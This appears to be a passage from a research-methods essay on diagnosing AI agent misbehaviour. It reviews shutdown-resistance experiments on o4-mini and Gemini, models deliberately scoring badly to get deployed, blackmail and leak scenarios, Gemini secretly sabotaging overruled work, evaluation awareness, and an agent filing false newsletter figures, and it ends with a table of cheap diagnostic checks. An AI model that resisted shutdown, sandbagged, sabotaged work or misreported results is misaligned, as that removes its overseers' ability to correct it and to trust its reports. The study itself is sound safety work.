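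In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated the central comparison with o4-mini. They used Palisade's published code and its measure of actual sabotage. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini bypassed the script in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger test. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it bypassed it in none of 100 runs.

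The write-up gives the standard error of the second result as 0.0, which is misleading because the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever p is zero, even after a single run. By the 3/n rule, a true rate of up to about 3% is still compatible with the result. The improvement is very unlikely to be luck, since a split of 15 to 0 would occur less than once in 10,000 times if the prompts made no difference. BlueDot's participant had changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions together, so the replication doesn't show which change mattered.

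The o4-mini replication still helps explain a disagreement between the two larger teams. Palisade had also tried clearer prompts, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. DeepMind ran those prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the ones it had written. The replication put DeepMind-style prompts into Palisade's environment, and resistance disappeared. For o4-mini at least, the wording probably explains most of the difference between the two teams' results.

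### An artefact, or a tendency that instructions can outweigh

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya conclude that unclear instructions caused the shutdown behaviour. If a model sabotages the script only when it can't tell which instruction takes priority, and complies even when told that it will be wiped, a survival drive explains little of the sabotage.

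A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that another explanation fits the results equally well. The model may recognise that shutdown would stop it reaching its goal and resist for that reason, but give more weight to an explicit order. A clear order would then hide the tendency without removing it. One of the post's writers replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment is no longer evidence of such a drive.

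Palisade's team has since said that it never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and agrees that a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. But it disputes that clear priorities solve the problem, because DeepMind's wording on which instructions take precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model Palisade tested. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that Palisade also argues that real AI models will often face conflicting instructions. Palisade also found that adding a warning that the model would never run again increased resistance in every model it tested, although the team thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

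"Artefact" seems too strong a word here. A broken mailing tool that returns 140 would mislead almost any model, whereas rates of sabotage in the same shutdown test varied widely between models. The cause was partly the unclear priorities and partly something about the models, most likely a strong tendency to finish the task. The evidence for a drive to survive for its own sake is poor. The task-finishing tendency is still a reason for anyone running an agent to worry, because no one can write a priority rule for every conflict in advance.

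It would help to rerun the experiment with the same clear priorities but more pressure. The BlueDot participant suggests raising the stakes or making the shutdown look like a system fault. If sabotage returned, it would mean the clear instruction had only outweighed the tendency to sabotage. If sabotage stayed at zero across many such changes, the case for confusion as the cause would be stronger.

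A gradual decline in the behaviour as instructions become firmer doesn't establish its cause. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, one writer makes this point about a related case, in which models deliberately scored badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would prevent their deployment. Firmer instructions could be clearing up confusion or overriding a wish to be deployed.

Gerson and Aditya changed that test so that the user no longer seemed to want a low score. DeepSeek R1's rate of deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's from 31.6% to zero. They attribute the whole effect to confusion. But the version that produced R1's 4.2% rate also moved the warning about deployment to a changelog at the bottom of a longer file, with a note that models would not see it. R1's rate may have fallen because it understood the user better or because the warning was easier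 to overlook.

Rerunning a test with a clearer instruction can help show whether a model misunderstood the original, but the evidence is weaker if the new instruction also forbids the behaviour. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* (2026), a small study on the forum LessWrong, tested five newer models in scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. Repeated warnings did little, while a ranked list of goals worked better as it became more specific. The strictest list also told models not to rationalise harmful choices, after Gemini 3.0 Pro had done so. This makes the list a useful safeguard, but the improvement is weaker evidence that Gemini had merely misunderstood.

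With enough attempts, someone can probably find a prompt that produces a strange behaviour and another that removes it. Palisade's team says it found the shutdown behaviour on about its second try, which is more impressive than finding it on the two-hundredth. Researchers who test several wordings should publish how many they tried and the result of each.

### Models that suspect a test

In its reasoning, Gemini often seemed to treat the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. Google DeepMind used another copy of Gemini to label the reasoning, and found this suspicion in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one. Non-compliance was much rarer with the instruction, so the number of runs that were both suspicious and non-compliant fell from roughly 310 to 140 per thousand. The post gives no figure for the runs in which Gemini complied. If suspicion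 was equally common in those, it would not explain why Gemini sometimes resisted.

A model that suspects it is being tested may break a rule because it thinks getting round the rule is the puzzle, or it may behave better because it thinks someone is grading it. Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did the latter in the LessWrong experiment on cheating. In the small study of newer models, telling the models they were in an evaluation reduced harmful choices only slightly.

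Comparing runs in which the agent voices suspicion of a test with runs in which it doesn't is an inexpensive first check, but it needs many runs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory where colleagues had overruled its objections to an experiment. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs: seven of the 12 in which it voiced suspicion (58%) and four of the other eight (50%). That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs.

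A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Sorting runs by whether the model wrote that it suspected a test would put most of the runs in which it did suspect one in the wrong group.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish noticing that a situation is artificial from working out what the test measures. A model that has only noticed the artificial setting has not identified which behaviour would earn a good grade. Kimi sometimes wrote that the investor email might be part of a test, but it disclosed the surveillance about equally often whether or not it wrote this.

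Palisade Research's *Help Keep AI Under Human Control* acknowledges that behaviour becomes a less reliable guide to a model's motives as models get better at recognising tests. Low-budget experiments have a small advantage here, because an agent that runs a real newsletter has real subscribers and a real mailing service. Restarts with simulated tools lose some of that advantage. The owner can at least give the simulated service realistic delays, names and error messages, and compare the restarts' results with the original run's. In a second set of restarts, the owner could tell the agent that it is being tested. If the false reports then stop, suspecting a test can affect this behaviour, and a low rate of false reports in any test is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

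### The order of checks, cheapest first

The first three checks need only the log, and the others need restarts. The costs below are for the newsletter agent, with each version of the prompt or model restarted 20 times from just before the report.

| Check | Extra cost | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: did a tool return or pass on false data? | None | The false data is an artefact, and the model's handling of good data remains untested | Those tools did not supply the false figure |
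| Instructions: does the prompt as sent contain a gap or conflict? | None | The wording is a possible cause, which a rerun has to confirm | There is no obvious fault, though the model may still have misread the prompt |
| Limits: was the agent short of money, steps or time? | None | Shortage is a possible cause, and an interrupted run has an unknown outcome | Shortage is a poor explanation |
| Repetition: does the failure recur with nothing changed? | 8 cents | The failure is repeatable from this starting point | Zero in 20 still allows a rate of up to about 15% |
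| Changed wording: does the rate change clearly? | 8 cents more | The wording is part of the cause in this set-up | This change has little effect here, but another might |
| Changed model: does another model behave differently? | About $4 | The choice of model is part of the cause | The models share a tendency, or the set-up misleads both |

Checking the tools first is worthwhile even when the behaviour looks deliberate. The agent that tried to reach UK AISI's own systems set off a security alert, but its task was unsolvable, so its attempt to cheat is weak evidence of what it would have done with a solvable one. UK AISI also points out that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, which a researcher can often check by reading the prompt.

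The owner should keep looking after finding one cause, because several can contribute. If the mailing tool was faulty, the owner should repair it and restart. If false reports continue at the same rate, the fault did not matter much. If they become rarer but don't stop, the tool was only part of the cause, and the next check is still worthwhile.

The owner should rerun the agent unchanged before changing the wording, to learn how often the false report occurs. If the agent reports 140 in 12 of 20 unchanged restarts and in two of 20 with a clearer instruction, the instruction almost certainly helped. Without the unchanged restarts, the owner could compare the new results only with the original false report, and might credit the new wording for what was really luck.

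If a stronger model reports nine where the cheap one reports 140, the two could still differ in either ability or disposition. The owner can give the cheap model the same saved prompt and ask only for the mailing service's latest count. If it answers anything other than nine, it may be unable to find the right figure in a long history. If it answers nine every time but keeps writing 140 in the Friday report, inability to read the count no longer plausibly explains the error.
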